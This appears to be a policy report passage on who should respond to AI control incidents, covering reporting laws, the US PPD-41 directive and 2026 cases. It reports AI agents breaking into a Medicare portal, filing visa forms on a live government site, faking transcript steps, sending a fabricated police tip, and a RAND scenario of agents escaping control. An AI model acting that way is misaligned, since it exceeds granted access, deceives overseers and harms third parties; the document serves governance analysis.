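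Voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses go to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should list the systems the agent compromised and explain why it acted outside its limits. This is the only practice that directly addresses the incident's origin.

All ten practices are voluntary, and the document is expressly not legal guidance. According to the National Law Review article, courts are likely to treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct anyway. That may give large developers a reason to comply, but it does not help an investigator if the evidence has already been deleted.

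### Reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

Binding rules classify incidents differently, and most of them require severe harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, obliges developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
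- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage;
- a loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

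The first situation is normally an attack, and the fourth is autonomous misbehaviour. The other two can have any origin. The act does not define "loss of control", so the term could cover a model that a hacker has taken over as well as one that misbehaved on its own. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody and did far less than a billion dollars of damage, so it could have qualified only as deception. Some agents did fake steps in their transcripts, but OpenAI could reasonably have argued that this did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The most serious control incident of the summer may therefore have fallen outside California's duty to report.

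New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original 2025 text included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. This is close to the federal idea of an uninstructed action. The amended act closely follows California's list instead, which is simpler for developers but removes the clearest state-level description of autonomous misbehaviour.

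The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its result. An AI system's failure or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems report these incidents to national market surveillance authorities, though most of the rules for such systems apply only from December 2027 or later. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code sets deadlines for these reports and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own weights to an outside system.

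| Rule | Main test | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US key practices | Significant uninstructed action that breaks the operator's limits | None that binds | CAISSI and the NSA's centre |
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
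| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
| EU code, general-purpose models | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |

Congress may add another deadline. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

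The European rules show that provisional reporting can work. A provider of a high-risk system must report once there is a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm, but may send an incomplete first report and finish it later. Under the code of practice, signatories update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. They can take weeks to analyse the root cause without delaying the first notice. The scheme works because an incident can count as serious whatever its origin, so the first report does not have to wait for the origin, which takes longest to establish.

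These laws determine who is notified of an incident. If an AI agent blacked out a region served by Californian and European companies, its developer might have to inform California's emergency office and the EU's AI Office, and could choose to tell CAISSI as well. Being notified would not put any of them in charge of the response. California's 24-hour notice comes closest to a call for help, because the developer can send it directly to the police or a public safety agency and does not have to know by then whether anyone attacked it.

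## The US cyber directive of 2016: three tracks at once

Since 2016 the United States has had a plan for responding to a computer break-in before anyone knows who is behind it. President Obama signed the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), or PPD-41, on 26 July 2016. According to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*, his homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, said it would help answer a question she heard too often from companies and citizens: "In the wake of an attack, who do I call for help?" The directive gives agencies different jobs, which all start at once.

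### Who does what

The FBI leads threat response. It gathers evidence at the victim's site, links related incidents, works out who is responsible and tries to stop them. The Department of Homeland Security, now through its cybersecurity agency CISA, leads asset response. It helps the victim protect and repair its systems and finds others with the same weakness. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) leads intelligence support. It assembles what the intelligence agencies know about the threat and identifies gaps in that knowledge.

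The victim runs its own response. When the victim is a private company, the federal government normally stays out of the response but keeps itself informed. Under separate rules in the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the Secretary of Defense is responsible for military networks and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence networks.

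An official message quoted in Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD 41 United States Cyber Incident Coordination* compares a cyber incident to an arson, with the asset responders as the firefighters. The comparison explains the design well, since firefighters do not wait to learn who lit the fire, but it assumes that someone lit it deliberately.

### The severity scale and the coordination group

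Federal agencies rate incidents on a scale with six levels, which SecurityWeek summarises roughly as follows.

| Level | Colour | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to affect public health or national security |
| 2 | Yellow | May affect them |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on them |
| 4 | Red | Likely to have a significant impact on them |
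| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to large-scale critical infrastructure services |

An incident is "significant" at level 3 or above. According to CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), which was published for comment, a White House committee of senior officials called the Cyber Response Group agrees on the level. If the group cannot agree, the National Security Council decides.

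The National Security Council's senior committees or the Cyber Response Group can order a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for a significant incident, and any two agencies that usually attend the Response Group can request one. A coordination group must also form when a significant incident affects infrastructure where Homeland Security has determined that a cyber incident could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

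The three lead agencies normally belong to the group, along with the department responsible for the affected sector, such as the Department of Energy for a power grid. The members agree on priorities, share information and coordinate public statements, but the group cannot give them orders. The directive says that the group is "not to alter agency authorities", and each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless its head agrees otherwise. If the group wants the FBI to hand over a copied server, for example, it has to persuade the FBI. Disputes that the members cannot settle go up to the Response Group. Each of the three agencies leads its own track, and none leads the whole response.

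### SolarWinds, December 2020

In the spring of 2020 intruders hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, SolarWinds software that organisations use to monitor their networks. About 18,000 customers received a tainted update, and the intruders chose a much smaller number of them to spy on. The security company FireEye discovered this while investigating a breach of its own network and made it public on 13 December. CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected versions the same day. On 16 December the FBI, CISA and ODNI announced that they had formed a coordination group.

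Their joint statement followed the directive's division of labour. The FBI was investigating to identify and disrupt the intruders, CISA was helping the victims, and ODNI was collecting what the intelligence agencies knew. On 5 January 2021 the three agencies and the NSA said that the intruders were "likely Russian in origin" and seemed to be after intelligence. The White House formally named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, on 15 April. CISA had ordered the disconnection more than three weeks before the agencies' public assessment and four months before the formal accusation.

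The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the response in January 2022, along with that of a second group formed for attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers. Agencies told the auditors that having one forum had improved coordination among them and with private companies. They also said that sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult, and that some agencies had preserved too little data for investigators. In 2023 the inspector general of Homeland Security found that CISA had lacked enough staff, secure space and backup communications during the SolarWinds response. Running tracks in parallel requires several well-staffed teams at once, and assigning responsibilities to agencies does not provide them.

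In May 2021 President Biden created a Cyber Safety Review Board and ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds intrusions, but the board instead examined a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software.

SolarWinds is good evidence that the design can work while the attacker is unknown. It is much weaker evidence that the design can work when it is unclear whether an incident was an attack, because malicious code hidden in an update left little doubt that it was. It also showed the limits of federal power over private systems, since CISA's order bound only civilian federal agencies, a small fraction of Orion's customers. FireEye, Microsoft and GoDaddy, a company that registers internet names, took over a web address that the malicious code depended on and used it to switch the code off in many networks, but this did not remove intruders who had already created another way in.

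### What remains in late 2026

PPD-41 appears to still be in force, since a presidential directive stands until a president revokes or replaces it, and there is no public sign of either. DiMolfetta, in *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, reported that the administration planned to re-examine it alongside a new national cyber strategy. The detailed national plan for carrying out the directive dates from December 2016. CISA's *NCIRP Background* still listed that version as current in 2025, so the 2024 update seems to have remained a draft.

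The intelligence track has changed most. PPD-41 makes ODNI the lead, acting through the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. In August 2025 the then Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she would dissolve the centre and move its work to other parts of her office, according to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*. Her office argued that the centre duplicated work done elsewhere. Officials who spoke to Defense One (2025) called it critical for sharing cyber information across the government and with other countries. In July 2026 ODNI's web page for the centre, *CTIIC*, still described it as the federal lead for intelligence support. A company following the published plan might be trying to reach an office that no longer exists.

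The director's role has grown. Jay Clayton, who now holds the post, also became acting national cyber director in November 2026 (Geller, 2026, *US intelligence chief gets additional role as acting national cyber director*). CISA, which leads asset response, has no place on the White House's new AI task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). The directive gives intelligence and asset response equal standing, but the president's recent appointments favour intelligence.

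Military networks still have a separate arrangement. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum that lets the director of the NSA issue emergency directives for national security systems. When hackers entered an Air Force cloud platform in early 2026, the Pentagon's cyber defence command dealt with them, according to the Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026).

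### Parallel tracks or a single lead

Parallel tracks let responders start work without first guessing the cause. In the power grid example, the FBI could copy the agent's logs and maintenance tickets while CISA helped the grid company work without the agent and looked for other companies that use it. Intelligence officers could check whether foreign hackers had been interested in the grid. Each of these steps is useful whatever the cause. If the FBI spends four hours wrongly suspecting the contractor, CISA's work continues in the meantime. Evidence is also less likely to be lost, because specialists are looking for each kind.

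Choosing a single lead, whether the FBI or the energy regulator, already involves a guess about the incident's origin. Whoever leads will probably look hardest for the kind of cause they know best. This seems the strongest reason to prefer parallel tracks while the origin is unknown.

This arrangement burdens the victim. At three in the morning, the grid company may have a handful of people who understand the switching system, and the FBI, CISA, the Department of Energy and a regulator may all want to question them while they are trying to restore power to a hospital. PPD-41 tries to prevent this by requiring the first agency that hears of an incident to tell the others, and by having field staff from the threat and asset tracks coordinate with each other and, if needed, work at the victim's site. The rules are sensible, but agencies that found information sharing slow after SolarWinds will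 probably still ask the victim questions it has already answered.

Agencies may also disagree over how to handle evidence. The FBI wants a machine left as it is, whereas CISA's engineers may want to rebuild it so the company can resume work. The directive requires responders to balance the investigation, national security, public safety and a quick return to normal, but doesn't rank them. A single lead could settle such a dispute quickly, but under PPD-41 an unresolved dispute goes to a committee in Washington, and the engineers may well have rebuilt the machine before the committee meets.

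The most serious complaint is that nobody can order a shutdown. If the grid agent misbehaved on its own, somebody has to stop its other copies, and no member of a coordination group has that power over private companies. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, want clear accountability in federal leadership on AI. The lack of it would do the most harm when a shutdown is needed.

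One reply is that tracks can run under a shared command, which US emergency doctrine calls unified command. When several agencies have legal responsibility for a disaster, each sends a commander to the same post, and together they approve one set of objectives and one plan. A single operations chief directs the work in the field. The agencies keep their own legal powers, but a crew does not receive contradictory orders from the fire service and the police. A cyber coordination group is looser. It aligns agencies' plans but has no operations chief. Its members could adopt unified command without learning a new system, because PPD-41's annex already requires agencies to keep staff trained in the national incident management system, which includes unified command.

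Unified command would help when one agency wants to preserve the machine and another wants to rebuild it. It would not help much with the shutdown, because each commander would have only the powers they brought with them. A single lead would have the same problem, since appointing one person to switch off a private company's AI model changes nothing if no law lets the government do it. The complaint is about missing legal powers, which Congress could grant under either arrangement. Once somebody has such a power, it is better for one named official to use it, because a committee may still be discussing the matter when the next copy of the model acts.

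### Where the directive falls short for AI

On paper, PPD-41 does not require an attacker. Its introduction lists malfunction and human error among the dangers to computer networks. It defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, their information or the infrastructure they control. The blackout fits this definition whatever caused it. The definition may not cover other harm by AI agents, such as the fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police, which damaged no computer system, or a payment that nobody approved, made by an agent using its valid login.

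The arrangements built on that definition do expect an adversary. The directive puts the FBI in charge of threat response because significant incidents often involve "at least the possibility of a nation-state actor". CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* list "Actor Characterization" among the factors in the federal severity score. If the FBI concluded that nobody had directed the grid agent, most of its task would be over, and no track would be responsible for finding out why the model acted as it did. CISA's duty to find others at risk from the same weakness comes closest, and would justify warning the other grid companies. But CISA would need the developer's customer list, and PPD-41 gives it no power to demand one. A further track to preserve the model and examine its behaviour would fill much of this gap. The NIST centre that receives voluntary reports of control incidents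 has relevant expertise, but it would need the power to obtain records.

The directive also has no role for a developer whose own model is the source of an incident. It treats private companies as victims or as partners who help. In July 2026 OpenAI would have qualified as a victim, because its agents had broken into its own package server, and it would therefore have run its own response. Under PPD-41 the government also "generally will defer to affected entities" in notifying other affected companies and the public. That is considerate towards a company attacked by outsiders, but when the company's own model is the source, it would leave the decision to warn others with the party that has most to lose from the warning.

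Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes a proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. This would give AI its own sector agency in a coordination group, but the proposal aims to protect models and data centres from cyber threats, so it again treats the developer as someone to defend.

The US rules for oil spills offer a better model. The company responsible for a spill works inside the unified command, because it has the equipment and knows the well, but a federal coordinator can give it orders. BP and the Coast Guard worked this way after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. A known weakness is that the company has a stake in the findings. Early official estimates of the leak were far too low, and BP had reason to welcome them because its fines depended on the volume. An AI developer would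 also have a stake in how investigators read its records. It should have to supply the records and help stop its model, but somebody else should interpret them.

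## Agents in government systems: who took charge in Australia and the United States

PPD-41 sets out how American agencies divide the work after a computer break-in, but none of them has the job of finding out why an AI model misbehaved. In 2026 the Australian and US governments each learned that AI agents under test had strayed into its websites. The developers identified the agents as theirs, so officials did not have to search for an attacker, but they still had to work out which body should deal with the matter.

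### Australia: a breach reported as a software flaw

Services Australia runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and publishes Medicare statistics through an online portal. Early on 19 June 2026 Australian time (18 June UTC), an unreleased OpenAI model broke into that portal. The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had asked the model, working as an agent, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. It found that the portal's server would carry out instructions sent through the public page, without an account or password.

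The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, created a small test file and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Nobody had told it to break in, so this was autonomous misbehaviour, although a flaw in the portal made the break-in possible.

| Date (Australian time) | Who learned of the breach | What they did |
|---|---|---|
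| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | Recorded it internally while reviewing past runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | Nobody in government | OpenAI's email reached an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team | Found the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency's executives, then the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Confirmed the flaw, rated the impact "low" and took the portal offline at 6 pm |
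| 17 September | Advisers to Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister | Asked for an urgent meeting |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, other ministers, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute | Began briefings across government |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach and about four weeks after the company recorded it. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

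Services Australia then confirmed that the flaw was real, closed it and searched its logs for anything else the agent might have done, as a security team normally would. ASD, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, contacted OpenAI's Australian staff and arranged a call with the company's security team in San Francisco. These were sensible steps. But although OpenAI wrote that a model had broken in, it sent the email to an inbox for software flaws and described a "security vulnerability", and the government handled it as one.

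On 19 September somebody in Gallagher's office asked Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute. He had not, because the effort had gone into settling the matter "from a cyber incident perspective". The minister's office suggested sending advice to the institute on the Monday, since people would ask when it had been told. The delay probably did no harm, because the agent's run had ended three months before. If copies of the model had still been working on similar tasks, the government would have lost nine days before telling the officials most likely to ask about them.

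Some of that time went on publicity. On 18 September, McDonald planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so there was less reason for secrecy, and a warning could have helped other governments with similar portals.

The agency was also still going through its logs that day, 91 days after the breach. A victim that kept its logs for only the usual 90 days would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the agent had done.

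### The hearing of 6 October and the government's review

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in late September. On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) that Altman had declined to appear.

Kwon gave two reasons for the delay and the choice of inbox. OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*), and its staff thought of the breach as "a technical situation", so they looked for technical counterparts instead of ministers (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). The second reason matters more for deciding who leads, because whoever discovers an incident chooses whom to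 call based on what they think it is. A single contact point for all AI incidents would remove that choice.

The hearing also showed how much the discovery of breaches depended on OpenAI. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered its breach without the email. He said OpenAI's agents had got into data on at least five federal and state websites, and that the company had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for further cases, a search no victim or government could do itself. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified that his company had also searched and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Both companies were reporting on their own records, which the committee could not check.

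Orr said Anthropic would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it found such a case. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident, and had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Both companies said they would welcome compulsory reporting, but their existing practice was uneven. The day after the hearing, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the invented murder tip that one of its models had sent them in July. It had found the tip nine days earlier, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026).

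Kwon called the Medicare breach accidental. That is true in the sense that nobody at OpenAI wanted it, but it happened because the agent went around a barrier, not because of a faulty instruction or a wrong setting.

Australia's federal police did not investigate. They told the inquiry that nobody had formally reported a crime, and according to HeadTopics, the agent broke no current law. Albanese's department, Prime Minister and Cabinet, ran a "rapid review" with five other bodies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists them as the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, ASD, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but did not publish the findings. Services Australia therefore helped review its own handling of the breach, and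 outsiders cannot read the conclusions. For now, the tabled emails, which a senator had to request, are a better guide to how the agency handled it.

The Australian government plans a new AI safety regulator that can test models independently and impose penalties. It will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent a model's harmful acts, and introducing compulsory reporting within a fixed time, with some protection for companies that report promptly. None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations set no reporting rule or start date.

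### Twenty visa applications

In the milder American case, Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August 2026. (PJ Media dates the 19 to August 2025, but other reports agree on 2026.) The State Department processed none of them and said nobody had hacked its systems.

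Anthropic found the applications while reviewing old transcripts and told officials on 8 October. The State Department confirmed the numbers. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that Trump had announced on 4 October, took up the matter. In a statement, it told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat, and said this process was "not optional".

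The statement set no penalty for disobeying and cited no law that made the process compulsory. Anthropic still complied. It assured the Force that the activity had stopped, and it cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it strong reasons to satisfy the White House. A foreign developer, or one that disputed the facts, might have asked for the legal basis.

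HuffPost Greece also reports that the Force described the episodes as unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems. "Unauthorised" is accurate, but "fraudulent" implies an intent to deceive, and there is no sign of one. The word did no damage here because everyone already knew the cause. If the cause were unknown, the same word from the Director of National Intelligence would push everyone else to look for a culprit.

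### The American bodies at the end of 2026

The Force coordinates the government's AI policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton chairs it, and its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. It has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, so they are due in the first half of February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says that its reported charter includes whether the law should require laboratories to report breaches and attempts to get round safeguards.

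At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force assigned Michael to design a process for laboratories to report incidents. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices, which had their own reporting route. Four weeks later, the Force discussed progress on national reporting standards and ways to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). This was urgent because the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

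The Justice Department set up its own task force by a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The task force organises the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, keeps investigations from interfering with each other and serves as the department's contact with the Force. The FBI and the National Security Division have seats on it. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the memorandum directs the task force against misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. That list covers a case in which a model misbehaved on its own only if prosecutors decide that the model's developer broke the law.

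The centres at NIST and the NSA only receive voluntary reports of control incidents, and CISA has no seat on the Force. Experts told Geller that the Force could therefore have trouble dealing with infrastructure operators, the companies CISA knows best. CISA is also short of people after losing about a third of its workforce. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences* reports that the agency has since added more than 200 people and expects more than 400 others in the coming months.

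No public document appears to put any of these bodies in charge of responding to a control incident. Clayton comes closest to filling that role in practice, because he chairs the Force and spoke for the government on the visa forms. He is also acting national cyber director, although Trump has nominated Kirsten Davies to that post. His influence therefore depends on holding several offices at once. He would probably respond to a company that called him in the middle of the night, but a successor in any one of those offices might not.

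### Comparing the candidates

A body that leads the response to autonomous misbehaviour must be able to stop a system, understand it, obtain the developer's records and judge them impartially. The table rates the likely candidates on these points as of the end of 2026.

| Candidate | Power to stop a system | Technical skill | Access to developers' records | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect software; none over private operators | Strong on networks, weaker on model behaviour; rebuilding its staff | Voluntary | No stake in the developers' success |
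| FBI | Can seize equipment with a warrant, if it suspects a crime | Strong on intrusions | Warrants and subpoenas in a criminal case | Independent of developers, but trained to look for a culprit |
| NIST centre | None | Tests advanced models | Voluntary agreements with the main developers | Needs the developers' goodwill |
| NSA and other intelligence agencies | Only over national security systems | Very strong on cyber operations; also evaluates models | Voluntary partnerships | Independent of developers, but secretive |
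| Sector regulators | Can give orders to the companies they supervise | Know the grid or the bank, seldom the model | Through supervised companies, seldom from developers | Varies by sector |
| New body | Whatever Congress grants | Would have to recruit | Whatever Congress grants | Depends on who appoints its head |

No existing body does well in every column. The FBI has the strongest legal tools, but it needs evidence of a crime before it can use them, and there may be no suspected crime.

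The US government has one tool for restricting a particular model directly, and can use it at very short notice. *Anthropic in talks with Trump administration to reverse AI model restrictions* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The Commerce Department did this with export controls, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government. Such an order would have been little use against the summer's control incidents, because OpenAI's agents were running inside an American company, and it would not help the imaginary grid company, whose agent comes from a foreign developer. Security executives and researchers responded to the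 order with an open letter asking for future decisions to follow a more transparent and scientific process. Any emergency power to stop a model should at least come with a written reason and an expiry date.

The NIST centre and the NSA have most of the skill needed to judge a model's behaviour. In June, Horizon said that some evaluation work might move from the NIST centre to the NSA. OpenAI and others in the industry argued that it should stay with a civilian agency, and OpenAI wanted the NIST centre to have a more central role. They have an obvious interest in being tested by a body that cannot punish them. The better argument for a civilian agency is that police, regulators, foreign governments and victims would all need the findings of an inquiry into a control incident, and intelligence agencies are bad at publishing. The NSA could still join the inquiry if the incident turned out to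 be a foreign attack.

A body's independence from a developer is also not enough if the two have quarrelled. Michael comes from the Pentagon, which earlier in 2026 declared Anthropic a procurement-security risk after the company resisted some military uses of its models. Anthropic sued the government, alleging retaliation. Michael may design a fair reporting process, but Anthropic would have reason to hesitate to send a damaging report to an office next to the one it is suing. Other developers have the opposite problem because they sell to the Pentagon.

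The NIST centre seems the best existing body to work out why a model misbehaved, provided that Congress gives it the power to demand records. CISA is the natural choice to help victims and find others at risk. Neither should probably have the power to order a system stopped, because a scientific centre that can shut a company down would soon lose the cooperation it depends on, and CISA lacks the knowledge to decide alone. A new regulator like the one Australia plans could do all three jobs, but it would take years to staff, and governments need somebody to do them in the meantime.

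### Proposals for a responsible body

Researchers were asking for such preparation well before 2026. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, published in 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: a powerful model that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a model's weights, and users who get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They argue, borrowing from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, that a government can prepare for a threat without knowing its exact nature or timing. This is right, and their scenarios cover both attacks and autonomous misbehaviour. But the cause is known in each scenario, whereas an official facing an unexplained blackout would first have to decide which scenario applied.

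The incident regime proposed in 2025, under which developers would notify a single agency within 24 hours, avoids that difficulty. More ambitiously, developers would also have to write a "national security case" for each advanced model before releasing it, and after an incident the agency would help to change the developer's safety and security procedures. The justification is a comparison with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where American law already requires something similar. The comparison is strong on reporting but somewhat weaker on response because, unlike a crashed aircraft, a model can have copies still running under other companies' control, with the same fault in an unknown place. A bigger gap is that the regime starts only once a developer has released a model, while the Medicare breach, the visa forms and the break-in at Hugging Face all began in internal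 tests.

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, has warned that an AI emergency may at first look like an ordinary outage or security failure. This is a reason to have a contact point that accepts every kind of report, rather than a specialised office that people call only once they suspect an AI model. Services Australia's inbox was open to everyone, but its staff had no instructions to pass messages about AI agents to the AI Safety Institute. A one-sentence instruction to do so would have saved most of the nine days.

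More recent proposals concentrate on the inquiry afterwards. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that current rules do not reliably lead companies to report incidents or outsiders to investigate them. Californian officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach fell below their state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent external investigation. GovAI is clearly right about the gap, but an inquiry that starts weeks later would not settle who directs the response on the first night, so a provisional lead would be needed as well.

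Critics of new rules fear the rules would hold back American companies, and the administration shares that concern. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues instead that managing AI's risks supports American leadership. That argument gained some support in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused training and shelved a release after its agents misbehaved. This probably cost the company more than a duty to report would have.

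### Should developers answer for their agents?

On 17 October, Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, 2026). He rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its maker. He also said he had told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat.

There are good reasons to give the developer a duty to act even when nobody directed the harm. The developer is normally the only party that can stop every copy of a model and the only one with the transcripts. Without that duty, autonomous misbehaviour would be the one kind of incident for which nobody was responsible. The duty also gives developers a reason to monitor their tests before a victim complains. When an agent is being tested internally, as in the Medicare and visa cases, the developer is also the operator, and no one else could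 reasonably be blamed.

Holding the developer responsible works less well for agents that customers run. An operator may have switched off the approval step or given an agent permission to delete everything, or an adversary may have hidden an instruction in a ticket. Holding the developer responsible in every such case would be unfair and, more importantly, would decide the incident's origin before anyone had investigated. The principle is also of little use when criminals run an open-weight model on their own machines, because the developer can neither see nor stop what they do with it.

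Being responsible for harm is also different from leading the response. Clayton's principle does not help the grid company decide whether to let the developer's engineers log in, and it gives those engineers more reason to worry about what the records contain. A developer told to patch its victims' systems should do so under each victim's control, after someone else has copied the evidence.

Strict responsibility depends on companies disclosing incidents, but it can discourage them from doing so. Services Australia learned of the breach from an OpenAI email, and the State Department learned of the visa forms from Anthropic. Clayton wants a comprehensive reporting process and candid exchanges with companies, but a developer that expects punishment for every report has a reason to search its old transcripts less thoroughly. Australia plans to protect companies that report promptly and is considering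 a criminal offence for those that fail to prevent serious harm. This approach handles the problem better than a statement with neither penalties nor protection. Its success will depend on the length of the reporting period, which the government has not yet announced, and on whether companies may leave the incident's origin blank in a first report.

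## The RAND exercise: officials who did not know who was attacking

In the Medicare and visa cases, the developers told officials whose agents had misbehaved. RAND, a US policy research organisation, has tested the harder situation, in which nobody tells them, in an exercise called "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on the exercise, which RAND ran four times over two months from the spring of 2025.

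### Two hours as the president's advisers

Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The participants played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor and led the discussion.

In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. It had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Intelligence reports described similar attacks worldwide but did not identify the perpetrator. The players had to discuss who was responsible, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

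RAND then moved the scenario forward a week. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, for no known reason. They recommended new actions and reviewed their first ones.

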